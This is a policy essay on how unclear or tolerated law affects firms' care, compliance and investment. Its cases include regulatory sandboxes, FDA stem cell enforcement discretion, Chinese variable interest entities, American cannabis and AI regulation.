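Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead a firm to take either more or less care than is best for society. They first set out the algebra in a working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

Suppose a firm is taking exactly the socially best amount of care and considers taking slightly less. Let *F* be the chance that a court would find it in breach and *L* the harm it does to others, which it must pay for in full if the court does so. Let *L′* be the extra harm from a small cut in care and *F′* the resulting rise in the chance of a finding. The incentive to cut care is then

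(1 − *F*) × *L′* − *F′* × *L*

The first part of the expression is the extra harm that the firm expects never to pay for, which encourages carelessness. The second is the added risk of having to pay for all the harm, which encourages caution. The firm takes too little care if the whole expression is positive and too much if it is negative.

An invented example shows both results. A firm can do no safety testing, a middle level that costs 10, or a top level that costs 25. The fine for a breach is 100, and a clear rule would require the middle level. Under an unclear rule, the firm thinks there is a 60 percent chance that officials would find it in breach if it does no testing, 30 percent at the middle level and 10 percent at the top. The table gives the cost of testing plus the expected fine.

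| Testing | Clear rule, every breach pursued | Clear rule, one in five pursued | Unclear rule, every breach pursued | Unclear rule, one in five pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 60 | 12 |
| Middle | 10 | 10 | 40 | 16 |
| Top | 25 | 25 | 35 | 27 |

Under the clear rule, the middle level of testing is cheapest for the firm whether officials pursue every breach or one in five. Under the unclear rule, the cheapest choice is the top level if officials pursue every breach, and no testing if they pursue one in five.

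The clear rule works here as long as officials pursue more than a tenth of breaches. The unclear rule produces the middle level of care only if they pursue between a third and three quarters. A government that deliberately tolerates an activity usually pursues few cases, so its unclear rule is more likely to produce too little care than too much. If officials pursue less than a tenth of breaches, the clear rule fails too. Lawsuits by injured customers would add to the expected cost of a breach and might keep the firm testing under either rule.

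In principle the government could keep the unclear standard and change the fine. A fine of 50 instead of 100 makes the middle level cheapest if officials pursue every breach, and a fine of 250 does so if they pursue one in five. Calfee and Craswell recommend such adjustments and show that the traditional advice, to divide the penalty by the chance of punishment, is right only in special cases. But officials would need to know how likely firms think a finding of breach is, and a government that leaves its standard vague would have trouble finding out.

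Calfee and Craswell show that courts' errors need not cancel out, even when courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Firms may still take too much care, especially if they are averse to risk. Too little care is most likely where the best level of care removes nearly all the danger, since little harm then remains for a court to charge to the firm. If a firm pays only for the harm above what the standard allowed, uncertainty always leads to too little care, because the penalty for falling just short of the standard is almost nothing.

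There is still a respectable argument for some uncertainty. Under a sharp threshold, every firm below the line goes ahead and every firm above it stops, regardless of how much each would gain. Under an uncertain standard, firms with a lot to gain accept the risk of a fine and the others hold back, which can be useful if officials cannot observe each firm's circumstances. This requires a credible chance of a fine, which toleration tends to remove. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, concludes that lower uncertainty tends to lead firms to take more compliant positions.

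### A clear rule can still be too weak

Supporters of early AI rules have a problem of their own, because weak rules may backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a game with a regulator, a developer that creates a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The two companies agree how to share the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the specialist then adds to it. Revenue grows with the safety of the final product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

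If the regulator sets a minimum safety level for the specialist alone, just below the level the companies would have reached without regulation, the final product becomes less safe. With the simplest values in the paper and an equal split of revenue, the unregulated product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company contributes half. With a minimum of 0.49 on the specialist, the developer contributes nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway or give up its revenue. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, and the specialist's profit falls almost to zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a minimum exists for every split in which both companies receive some revenue.

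The proposed remedy sets a minimum investment for both companies, 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist. Safety then doubles, and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each wants the other to invest more, and the rule stops either from backing out of a deal to do so.

The rule in this game is weak but clear. Everyone knows the minimum and the regulator enforces it strictly, so the result is not evidence that ambiguity reduces safety. If anything, it counts against hasty legislation, because the product was safer with no rule than with a clear but badly placed one. The result also depends on the simple form of the game. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing companies and does not find the backfiring effect. In this model, minimum standards raise investment in safety, although strict ones cut profits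 and might drive the developer out of the market. The paper covers everyday errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

### Whether clear rules go out of date

Critics of early rules usually object that technology changes faster than the rules can. By the time the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempted Amazon's delivery drones for testing, the approved models were already obsolete, according to *Fewer, Faster, Smarter* in Democracy Journal. This happened mainly because the FAA was approving particular machines one at a time. In 2016 it replaced most such exemptions with a general rule for small commercial drones, based on weight, altitude and keeping the drone in sight. Companies could then change models freely. But the line-of-sight condition held back deliveries, and the agency did not propose a general rule for longer flights until 2025.

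Supporters of clear rules usually answer the complaint that repeal takes a new majority by proposing sunset clauses, which make a rule lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, an American policy institute that argues for regulatory forbearance, recommends sunsets and compulsory periodic reviews for future AI rules. But good rules can lapse too, and firms can't tell in advance which rules will be renewed. A rule due to expire in three years therefore gives little certainty to a company planning for ten. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 as a temporary measure and extended it more than a dozen times, sometimes after it had expired, before making it permanent in 2015.

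The other common answer is delegated standards, in which the legislature writes a lasting duty, such as testing a product for foreseeable hazards, and a technical body fills in and updates the details. This works if the technical body keeps up. The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail on high-risk systems to European standards organisations, which fell behind schedule. In November 2025, more than a year after the Act entered into force, companies still lacked the standards meant to show them how to comply, and the European Commission proposed postponing the duties that depended on those standards.

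Neither device solves Collingridge's original problem, that lawmakers may not know which harm to regulate. A duty to report injuries or keep test records comes closer, because lawmakers can write such a duty clearly without guessing what the reports will contain. If the royal commission that worried about road dust had also asked drivers to report collisions, it would have learned about a larger danger, though it still would not have known what speed limit to set.

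## The argument for written and time-limited toleration

A government that leaves the law unclear can still publish a promise of leniency, set an end date and ask firms for reports in return. Supporters of written toleration hope that officials can then learn before they write permanent rules, while firms get fair warning of what will be punished. Whether a government can achieve both depends mainly on whom the promise binds and what happens when it expires.

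### Whom each promise binds

To get a no-action letter, a firm's lawyers write to an agency's staff, describing the planned product and identifying the rule it might break. If the staff are satisfied, they reply that they will not recommend enforcement as long as the firm does what it described. At the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, such a letter binds only the division that issued it. The commissioners can still bring a case, customers can still sue, and only the named recipient may rely on the letter.

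A no-action letter can be harder to withdraw than its legal status suggests. In 2014 CFTC staff told a New Zealand university that they would not act against PredictIt, its small market for bets on political events, if it limited each contract to 5,000 traders and $850 per trader. In 2022 they withdrew the letter and gave the market about six months to close. Traders and others sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court told the lower court to block the closure while the case continued, because the staff had given too little explanation. An agency that puts its leniency in writing may therefore have to justify ending it.

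A safe harbour protects anyone who meets its conditions, so nobody has to request it. Under a 1998 American copyright law, a website that hosts uploads does not owe damages for its users' infringements if, among other things, it removes material when the copyright owner complains. Congress put that protection in a statute, so courts must apply it. An agency can also write a safe harbour into a regulation, which binds the agency until it amends the text, or into a guidance document, which usually binds nobody.

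In a sandbox, a regulator chooses firms and supervises their tests. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, regulators usually admit small groups, often of four to twenty organisations, for three months to two years, and then report on what they learned. The legal relief varies. Utah's AI office can grant relief for up to two years, including exemptions from state rules, capped fines and time to correct breaches, but a firm with a Utah waiver must still obey federal and California law.

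| Instrument | Whom it protects | Whom it binds | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | The firm named in it | The office that issued it | The agency's leaders, other agencies, private plaintiffs |
| Safe harbour in a statute | Anyone who meets the conditions | Agencies and courts | Anyone whose claim the statute does not cover |
| Safe harbour in guidance | Anyone who meets the conditions | Usually nobody | The agency itself, other agencies, private plaintiffs |
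| Sandbox | Admitted firms | The regulator that runs it, within its own powers | Other regulators, other jurisdictions, injured customers |

### Evidence from the British sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, set up the first regulatory sandbox in 2015. Applicants had to offer a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers and show that they needed the FCA's help. The FCA gave each admitted firm a case officer, who helped it design a test and obtain authorisation. The firm then tried its product on a limited number of customers for six months, reported regularly, and submitted a final report before leaving. Between November 2016 and July 2019, 375 firms applied and the FCA admitted 118, in five groups.

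In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied whether the sandbox helped firms raise money. In their main sample of 56 young firms, they compared each firm's fundraising before and after entry with that of firms that entered later. On average, a firm raised money in 6.1 percent of quarters, and entry increased the chance of doing so by 3.1 percentage points, or about half. The amount raised went up by about 15 percent, or $700,000.

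The 15 percent figure is less reliable than the change in probability. Firms raised nothing in about 94 percent of quarters, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the percentage depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or thousands of dollars.

Cornelli and colleagues also found larger gains for small and young firms and for investments by foreigners and first-time backers. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This pattern fits the idea that the sandbox reassures investors who know little about a firm and saves the firm some legal expense. But the FCA picked firms it thought promising, and investors might have found them anyway. The FCA does not publish the names of rejected applicants, so outsiders cannot compare the firms it narrowly admitted with those it narrowly refused. Cornelli and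 colleagues matched 54 entrants with 158 similar firms outside the sandbox and found nearly the same effect. Matching can account for a firm's age, industry and location, but not for the quality of its idea.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate the FCA's choice of firms from any help the sandbox gave them. Firms that entered the sandbox did better than similar firms that did not, but no better after entry than before. This suggests that the FCA chose firms well, but gives no sign that the sandbox improved them. But the fundraising comparison has only 38 entrants and 38 matched firms, so it could easily miss a modest benefit.

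Hellmann and colleagues did find that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in its industry and other firms there raised more money. Competitors may have learned from the entrant what the FCA would accept. However, industries with a sandbox firm were only 5 percent of those in the data but contained about half of the high-growth companies, so the FCA was drawing entrants from industries that were already busy. Neither study measured whether customers were safer or whether the FCA wrote better rules as a result, which are the main reasons to prefer a supervised trial to an ordinary grey zone.

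### The American pause on stem cell clinics

In the United States, the FDA ran a much larger experiment with far less supervision. Hundreds of clinics were taking fat or bone marrow from patients, claiming to extract stem cells from it, and injecting the result as a treatment for joint pain, Alzheimer's disease, autism and many other conditions. Others used tissue from umbilical cords. In November 2017 the agency published guidance making clear that it regarded most of these products as unapproved drugs.

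In the same guidance, the FDA said that for 36 months it generally did not intend to enforce the requirements to get permission before testing the products in people or selling them. Clinics were to use the time to find out whether they needed permission and, if so, to apply for it. The main condition was that the product should not raise safety concerns. The FDA later extended the period by six months, to 31 May 2021, because of the pandemic. Clinics did not have to sign up or report anything to benefit, and every page of the guidance carries a notice that its recommendations are non-binding.

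In 2016, Leigh Turner, a public health researcher at the University of California, Irvine, and a colleague counted the clinics by searching for their advertisements and found 351 businesses. Turner (2021), in *The American stem cell sell in 2021*, repeated the search two months before the pause ended and found 1,480. The table also includes a 2017 count that the Pew Charitable Trusts (2019), an American research foundation, reported, and Turner's 2019 figure, which appears in Perrone (2021), *U.S. stem cell clinics boomed while FDA paused crackdown*.

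| Date | Clinics found |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 570 |
| May 2017 | At least 716 |
| 2019 | More than 1,200 |
| March 2021 | 2,754 |

The pause did not cause all of this growth. Before it began, the number of clinics was already rising by about 25% a year, and at that rate it would have reached about 1,700 by March 2021. Turner also says that better search methods explain some of the increase, though many firms announced their openings in press releases during the pause. The pause may therefore have encouraged up to about 1,000 additional clinics, but this estimate is very rough because different researchers made the counts.

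Very few clinics tried to comply. None had won approval for a stem cell product by September 2021, according to Perrone, and Turner found that most of the businesses were still selling after the deadline.

### Why a dated promise did not bring the clinics into line

Most clinics could not afford to do what the FDA wanted. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA lawyer, told Perrone that approval required a million dollars' worth of toxicology and animal studies just to show that a product was safe enough to use in people. The median price among the few businesses that published one was $4,000, so the studies would cost as much as 250 patients would pay at that price. Turner says in *After the FDA delayed enforcement of stem cell clinics* (Hiltzik, 2021) that the clinics had no research programmes or qualified stem cell researchers and no reasonable prospect of complying. The pause in enforcement gave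 such businesses three and a half years to sell their products.

The promise also misled some people about the law. *FDA disappointed with slow uptake of approvals for stem cell therapies* (Eglovitch, 2021) reports that in June 2021 Wilson Bryan, who ran the FDA's office for cell therapies, had to explain that enforcement discretion had not made unapproved products legal. The FDA's free advice also came late. Peter Marks, then director of its centre for biological products, wrote that the centre's quick, informal service for telling firms how the rules applied to them opened in June 2019, more than halfway through the original 36 months.

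Clinics had good reason to doubt that anything would happen at the deadline. In 2019 nearly everyone the Pew Charitable Trusts consulted doubted that the FDA had the resources to enforce its policy fully. During the pause, the agency won a court order against a Florida clinic, sued a group of clinics in California, and sent 14 formal warning letters and about 400 general ones. But when the pause ended, it told firms that they would be selling at their own risk and did not specify its enforcement plans, according to RAPS's *CBER Q&A addresses stem cell enforcement questions*. Mezher (2023) notes in *CBER's first untitled letter of 2023 dings clinic* that enforcement letters then fell off in 2022.

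The threat was weak. The Niche's *Big spike in FDA warning letters to unproven biologics firms* (2024), a post on a stem cell researcher's blog, counted nine warning letters to cell and tissue firms in the first nine months of 2024, an unusually active year. If the industry still had about 1,480 businesses, each had about a 1 in 1,480 chance of getting a letter in a given month. A clinic making $5,000 a month in profit would have had to expect a letter to cost it more than $7 million before stopping made financial sense. Patients' lawsuits and court orders added to the risk, but the FDA had brought only two cases seeking such orders during the pause.

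The FDA's legal authority was also in dispute. A California judge ruled against the agency in 2022, an appeals court reversed that decision in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025, almost eight years after the guidance. A clinic owner in 2021 could reasonably have hoped that the courts would rule for the clinics.

The agency learned little about safety in the meantime. Individual doctors, unlike drugmakers and hospitals, are not required to report complications to the FDA. Perrone writes that Pew researchers collected 360 reports of injuries from stem cell and similar treatments between 2004 and 2020, and only five came from the FDA's database. In one clinic's files, the FDA found a note about a patient who could not walk for six months after a knee injection, which Hiltzik quotes as classifying this as "Not really adverse event". If the FDA had required clinics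 to register and report injuries as a condition of the pause, it would at least have had a list of the clinics and some idea of which treatments were hurting people.

The FCA's position at the end of a test was much easier than the FDA's. It dealt with about 25 sandbox firms at a time, knew them all by name and had reports from each. Most of them wanted a licence because they could not grow without one, whereas stem cell clinics could do without approval because their patients paid cash. A deadline is believable when the regulator can act against everyone who ignores it, or when most firms have their own reasons to comply, and neither was true for the FDA.

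American health officials still use the method. In October 2026 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the FDA would not act against pharmacies that make six unapproved peptides (small protein-like molecules), according to Jensen's *HHS to allow compounders to make 6 unapproved peptides* (2026). Some states have gone further on stem cells. In March 2026 Wyoming became the fourth to allow their use without FDA approval, according to *'Right to Try' Laws Place Stem Cells Front and Center* (2026), although federal law overrides such state laws.

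### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires each EU member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, or to join one with other countries, and originally set August 2026 as the deadline. A company that follows the agreed test plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what happens during the test. It remains liable for any damage it causes to others, and the authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to help show that its product complies.

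Progress has been uneven. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a 2025 count of 31 national sandboxes focused on AI worldwide, including in countries such as Brazil and Singapore, so fewer than 31 were in the EU. In 2026 the EU amended its sandbox provisions through the Digital Omnibus, a law that revises several of its digital rules, while national authorities were setting up their schemes.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, give the fullest account of what regulators could learn from these schemes. They note that the Act's general wording and late technical standards leave companies to interpret many duties themselves. For example, a small company that builds software to rank job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, has to decide what counts as enough robustness, fairness or human oversight. In a sandbox, the company proposes a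 test, the authority responds, and they revise the test until they agree. The exit report records the result, and other authorities can compare these reports to see where the law is unclear or unworkable. The European Commission can then adjust the detailed rules. The bathtub in the title is a sociologist's diagram, used here to show how rules affect individual firms and how evidence from those firms gets back to regulators.

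Deckenbrunnen and colleagues conclude that some legal uncertainty is necessary for this learning, because a standard fixed too early would settle questions that nobody had yet examined. They say the uncertainty should be temporary, legal certainty should remain the aim, and lawmakers should not use the argument to justify leaving rules vague on purpose. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure what any authority learned. They also warn that companies usually know more about the technology than regulators do, and may steer the interpretation towards whatever is cheap to test.

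Regulators have learned from this approach in a few cases. France's data protection authority, which runs its own yearly sandbox, worked with the national employment agency in 2024 on a chatbot-like tool for jobseekers. The authority then recommended standard prompts that tell users to enter as little personal data as possible, and filters that block sensitive terms. Utah's AI office spent its first six months on mental health, and the state then passed a law on mental health chatbots.

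EU sandboxes may provide narrower information than the theory requires. An authority must publish yearly summaries of what the sandbox found, but it can publish an exit report only if the company agrees. Entry is voluntary, and the Act gives small firms priority. Authorities will therefore learn most about start-ups willing to accept close scrutiny, and much less about large developers or companies that expect a test to go badly.

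## Whether unclear law holds back investment

Supporters of clear rules argue that investors hold back until they know the law, because money spent on a laboratory or a clinical trial is lost if the government later bans the product. Consistent with this view, British start-ups raised money more often after the FCA admitted them to its regulatory sandbox. Defenders of a grey zone expect an early statute to block or burden projects that nobody yet understands. They argue that toleration lets firms build these projects and investors judge the results.

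The two sides often compare the grey zone with different alternatives. An activity the state tolerates usually attracts more investment than one it bans and prosecutes, but less than one it licenses on easy terms. So whether ambiguity helps investment depends partly on what the government would have done otherwise.

### When a firm gains by waiting

Ben Bernanke argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that a firm gives up some early profit when it delays a project it could not later undo, but gains information that may save it from a bad investment. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), where they treat the chance to invest as an option, like the right to buy a share later at a fixed price.

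Suppose a firm is considering a project that costs 100, which it could not recover. Within a year the government will either legalize the product, in which case the project pays 180, or ban it, in which case it pays 40. The two outcomes are equally likely. If the firm invests now, it gains 80 or loses 60, for an average gain of 10. If it waits and invests only after legalization, it gains 80 half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages 40, or about 36 in today's money at a discount rate of 10 percent. The firm should therefore wait, even though investing now is profitable on average.

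Changing one number at a time shows what this result depends on.

| Situation | Invest now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 36.4 |
| Legalization pays 300 instead of 180 | 70 | 90.9 |
| A ban leaves the firm 95 instead of 40 | 37.5 | 36.4 |
| The product also earns 30 during the undecided year | 40 | 36.4 |
| Late entrants earn 110 instead of 180 | 10 | 4.5 |

Waiting spares the firm an average loss of 30 and costs it less than 4, because it only delays the profit by a year. A larger profit after legalization therefore does little to speed up investment. Legalization would have to pay more than 760 to make investing at once the better choice, whereas leaving the firm 93 after a ban would be enough. Bernanke called this the bad news principle. It implies that a government can encourage investment more cheaply by promising a wind-down period or compensation after a ban than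 by promising generous terms after legalization. Pindyck made a related argument in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, that stability and credibility may matter more to investors than tax incentives.

The example is not extreme. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel ran simulations with plausible values and found that a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

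Competition can reverse the result. If the earliest firms sign up most of the customers, a late entrant may earn only 110 after legalization. Waiting is then worth about 4.5, and firms invest at once, as they do whenever late entrants would earn less than 122. The same unclear law can therefore delay investment in one industry and cause a rush in another, depending on how much of the market early firms can keep.

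The fourth row of the table matters most for long-lived grey zones. A tolerated business earns money while the law stays unsettled, as Dutch coffee shops have for 50 years. The theory of waiting also assumes that new information will arrive. If the government is waiting to see what firms build while firms are waiting to see what the government decides, neither gets the information it is waiting for.

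Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion tested the theory in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016). They compared American companies' capital spending with an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertain economic policy. Companies invested less when the index was high, and the effect was stronger for companies whose investments were harder to reverse, as Bernanke's argument implies. But the index covers taxes, elections and wars as well as regulation, and it tends to rise in bad times, so it is a poor measure of unclear law in any one industry.

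### Medical devices

Ariel Stern, a health economist, measured what unclear requirements cost the makers of high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), she found that the first device of a new type spent 34 percent longer, or 7.2 months more, in the FDA's approval process than the next one. She estimated that the delay added more than 7 percent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. That is $6.7 million on top of an average of $94 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*.

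*Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014), a doctoral thesis, attributes the longer approval time for the first medical device in a product category largely to uncertainty about what an application should contain and how reviewers would judge it. Stern found little sign that the delay came from reviewers needing time to understand a new technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some redesigned defibrillators into new product categories, and the first device in each category still took longer to approve, although reviewers knew the technology well.

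The FDA published its criteria for nine types of device already on the market. It did so for drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open, in 2008, when it had received applications for five products and approved four. Across the nine types, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. Publishing the criteria made requirements clearer without formally relaxing them, so it is better evidence for the effect of clarity than the deregulation that Rogers studied. There is no comparable penalty for going first with new drugs, for which the FDA has standard and detailed requirements.

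Some of the 40 percent probably has another cause. The FDA wrote its criteria after reviewing several products of each type, and that experience would have sped up later approvals even without published criteria. Stern's data also measure months in review rather than money invested, and cover only devices that firms chose to develop. Every firm knew it needed approval, so it faced a milder kind of uncertainty than a firm that doesn't know whether its product is lawful.

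The effect on small firms is closer to an effect on investment. Private companies with revenues under $500 million made 14 percent of the follow-on devices but only 7 percent of the truly new ones, Stern told Fierce Biotech. Pioneers pay to find out what the FDA requires and followers use the answer for free, so late entrants may do better than early ones. This gives companies more reason to wait, especially those with little cash.

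In *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, people connected with drug and device makers said a "caution first" culture also kept large, established companies out of areas without relevant rules. They complained about the complexity of existing rules too, so it is hard to tell from the interviews how much difference clearer rules alone would have made.

### Foreign money in Chinese internet companies

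The strongest evidence that unclear law doesn't hold back investment is the variable interest entity, the contract structure through which foreigners invest in Chinese internet companies. Sina, a web portal, used it to list on Nasdaq in 2000. Alibaba used it to list in New York in 2014 and raised $25 billion, then the largest initial public offering ever.

In 2011 Yahoo, then a major shareholder in Alibaba, revealed that the group had transferred its payments business, Alipay, to a Chinese company that Jack Ma controlled. Ma said the central bank's licensing rules made this necessary, and Yahoo said it had not learned of the transfer until months later. The shareholders negotiated compensation. Investors still bought Alibaba's shares in 2014, although the prospectus warned that the government might find the company's contracts unlawful.

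In July 2021 the Chinese government ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits and barred foreign investment in them, including through variable interest entities. When news of the plan leaked, TAL Education lost about 70 percent of its market value in a day and New Oriental lost more than half. Chinese companies raised about $13 billion from share sales in the United States in 2021 and less than $1 billion in 2022. The tutoring rules explain only part of the fall, because interest rates were also rising by then and American regulators were threatening to delist Chinese companies whose audits they could not inspect.

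In February 2023 China's securities regulator issued rules requiring companies to file with it when they list abroad, and said that companies using the variable interest entity structure could list if they met its requirements. Companies now have a procedure to follow, but there is still no statute that upholds the contracts on which the structure depends.

Toleration clearly brought in more foreign money than a ban would have, but we cannot infer from this how much more would have come if Beijing had opened the sector outright. The theory of waiting also applies less to buyers of listed shares, who can sell the same day and so are deterred much less by legal risk than a company building something it cannot resell.

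### American cannabis

American cannabis companies hold state licences for a business that federal law long treated as drug trafficking, without exception. In August 2013 Deputy Attorney General James Cole sent federal prosecutors a memo listing their priorities, such as preventing sales to minors and shipments to other states. The memo suggested that they could generally leave well-regulated state markets alone. In February 2014 the Treasury issued guidance on how banks could serve the industry.

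An index of cannabis shares rose by more than 1,400 percent between the memo and March 2014, according to Leafly, a cannabis website, and lost all the gain over the next 23 months. This is poor evidence for the memo's effect because Colorado opened the country's first recreational shops in January 2014, in the middle of the rise, and many of the companies in the market were tiny.

The memo's withdrawal is a better test, because it removed a written promise while the statutes and taxes stayed the same. Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, rescinded the memo on 4 January 2018. New Frontier Data (2018), an industry data firm, reported that cannabis shares fell by 21 percent that day but recovered to within 5 percent of their earlier value within a week. A Vanderbilt University law blog noted that Colorado's chief federal prosecutor had announced that his office would carry on as before. Two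 months later, according to McCoy of New Frontier Data, Sessions said that federal agents lacked the resources to change much. Since 2014, Congress had also barred the Justice Department from spending money to block state medical programmes. Investors seem to have based their decisions on what they expected prosecutors to do, with the memo itself adding little.

Cannabis companies also need bank accounts and loans. In January 2018, only about 400 of the country's 10,000 banks and credit unions served cannabis businesses (The Washington Times, 2018). Some observers expected even these to leave, because their guidance was based on the memo (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration's crackdown on pot sales could push banks out of cannabis*, 2018). By the Treasury's count, however, the number passed 600 in 2019. Access remained poor. Owners and managers told the GAO, which audits federal programmes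 for Congress, about closed accounts, high fees and high interest rates on loans. Two major credit card companies also prohibit cannabis purchases.

Tax does at least as much damage, and the tax law is clear. Section 280E, which Congress passed in 1982, stops businesses that sell the most tightly controlled drugs from deducting anything except the cost of their goods. A shop with sales of $1 million, goods that cost $500,000 and other expenses of $400,000 makes a profit of $100,000. At the federal rate of 21 percent, an ordinary company would owe $21,000 on that profit. Under section 280E the shop is taxed on $500,000 instead, so it owes $105,000 and loses $5,000 after tax. As with India's tax on crypto profits, the effect of a heavy tax has to be subtracted before slow investment can be attributed to unsettled law.

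Illegality also limited where cannabis companies could sell their shares. The big American exchanges and the main Toronto exchange refused businesses that grew or sold cannabis in the United States, so the largest American operators listed on the smaller Canadian Securities Exchange. Canadian growers, whose business was lawful at home, could list in New York. This clear legal status attracted investment from Constellation Brands, an American drinks company, which agreed in 2018 to put about $4 billion into one Canadian grower, Canopy Growth. Constellation lost most of the money.

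In April 2026 the US Justice Department moved state-licensed medical cannabis from Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs, to Schedule III but left recreational cannabis where it was, according to Taft's *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026). The change freed medical sales from section 280E. In June Trulieve, which has 206 medical dispensaries, became the first American cannabis company approved for listing on the New York Stock Exchange. MJBizDaily's *Trulieve to become first US cannabis company listed on NYSE* (2026) adds that companies with recreational businesses remain largely locked out. Trulieve had to move its recreational arm into a separate entity. It holds non-voting units in that entity and may convert them into ordinary shares if the exchange changes its policy, according to mg Magazine's *Trulieve Approved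 for NYSE Listing Following Medical-Only Restructuring* (2026).

Legal status also brought burdens. Roberts (2026), in *First DEA medical marijuana registrations issued*, reports that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had registered more than 900 medical dispensaries in seven states by the end of October, and that it told registered operators and applicants to set up compliant supply chains by 29 November. Cannabis companies sued over the requirements that month. Jackson (2026), in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, argues that the new rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug but not for cannabis.

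The legal status of recreational cannabis is still unsettled. The DEA held a hearing in the summer on moving all cannabis to Schedule III, and in October its judge refused to reopen the hearing for more testimony, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). By early November, both sides had filed their final briefs, and the judge had not yet made a recommendation.

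Trulieve's listing came within two months of the order, which suggests that federal illegality, more than any doubt about the company, had kept it off the exchange. The listing is weaker evidence about the effect of ambiguity, because the order made medical sales lawful, cut the tax and opened the exchange almost together, so later investment could be a response to any of these. Business also grew before these changes. The Conversation's *Legalizing recreational pot may have spurred economic activity* summarises research on banks in the first four states to legalize recreational sales, which points to a local boost despite the conflict with federal law.

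### Artificial intelligence

None of this evidence isolates the effect of unclear law on AI investment. The nearest comparison is with data protection. Jian Jia, Ginger Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) studied venture capital around May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Funding for EU technology start-ups then fell relative to American ones, in both money raised and number of rounds. The regulation was burdensome, and nobody yet knew how strictly authorities would apply it, so the fall could reflect the cost of the rules, doubt about their meaning, or both.

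Surveys are weak evidence here, because a firm that wants lighter rules has a reason to tell a researcher that the present ones deter it. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of European device regulation, makes a similar point about the claim that delays under EU rules reduce innovation. Until two studies appeared in 2026, the evidence for that claim came largely from companies' own reports. One of the two studies is an economic model, and the size of its estimates depends on the values its builders chose.

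Heavy spending on AI doesn't show that unclear law is harmless either. In August 2025 the American developer Anthropic agreed to settle a lawsuit by authors after downloading pirated copies of their books. The settlement came to $1.5 billion. Investors put $13 billion into the company at about the same time. That fits the rush in the table's last row, where firms would lose too much by entering late, but it also fits investors expecting high profits and treating lawsuits as one more cost. We can't observe how much they would have invested if the courts had already resolved the legal question.

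Unclear law may also affect some kinds of AI spending more than others. A data centre can run other software if a government forbids one product, so its owner risks less than a start-up whose only product is a medical chatbot. Total spending is mostly on big companies' infrastructure, so it could keep growing even if such start-ups fail to find backers.

### What data would settle the question

Investment databases record deals that happened, so to measure hesitation, researchers would need records of projects that firms and investors considered and then dropped, with dates and the reasons written down at the time. Loan rates and contract terms would also help, since an investor who fears a ban may still invest but demand a larger share or the right to withdraw.

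Researchers also need cases where the law became clearer without becoming more generous. The 2026 cannabis order did both, but researchers can use section 280E to separate the effects. Growers could already deduct most of their spending as the cost of goods, so the tax fell hardest on shops. If medical growers now borrow more cheaply and build more than recreational growers in the same state, lower taxes are unlikely to be the main reason.

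A ruling against the industry would be the most informative about whether unclear law holds back investment, because a favourable ruling brings relief as well as certainty. If a court decided that AI developers must pay for the copyrighted text they train on, and investment in those developers then rose relative to AI companies that use no such text, certainty would be the likely cause. If investment rose only after rulings in the developers' favour, that would suggest investors had mainly wanted leniency. Researchers could also compare the terms that investors offered similar companies in the weeks before and after a sudden intervention, such as the June 2026 shutdown of a frontier model in the United States.

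## Whether unclear law moves activity abroad

Advocates of clear rules often warn that an industry without them will leave the country. India has never settled whether crypto trading is lawful, and by most estimates its traders now do most of their business on foreign exchanges. But India also taxes crypto unusually heavily, and the tax may explain the move better than the unclear law does. Most of the trading moved abroad after the tax began, two years into the current period of legal uncertainty.

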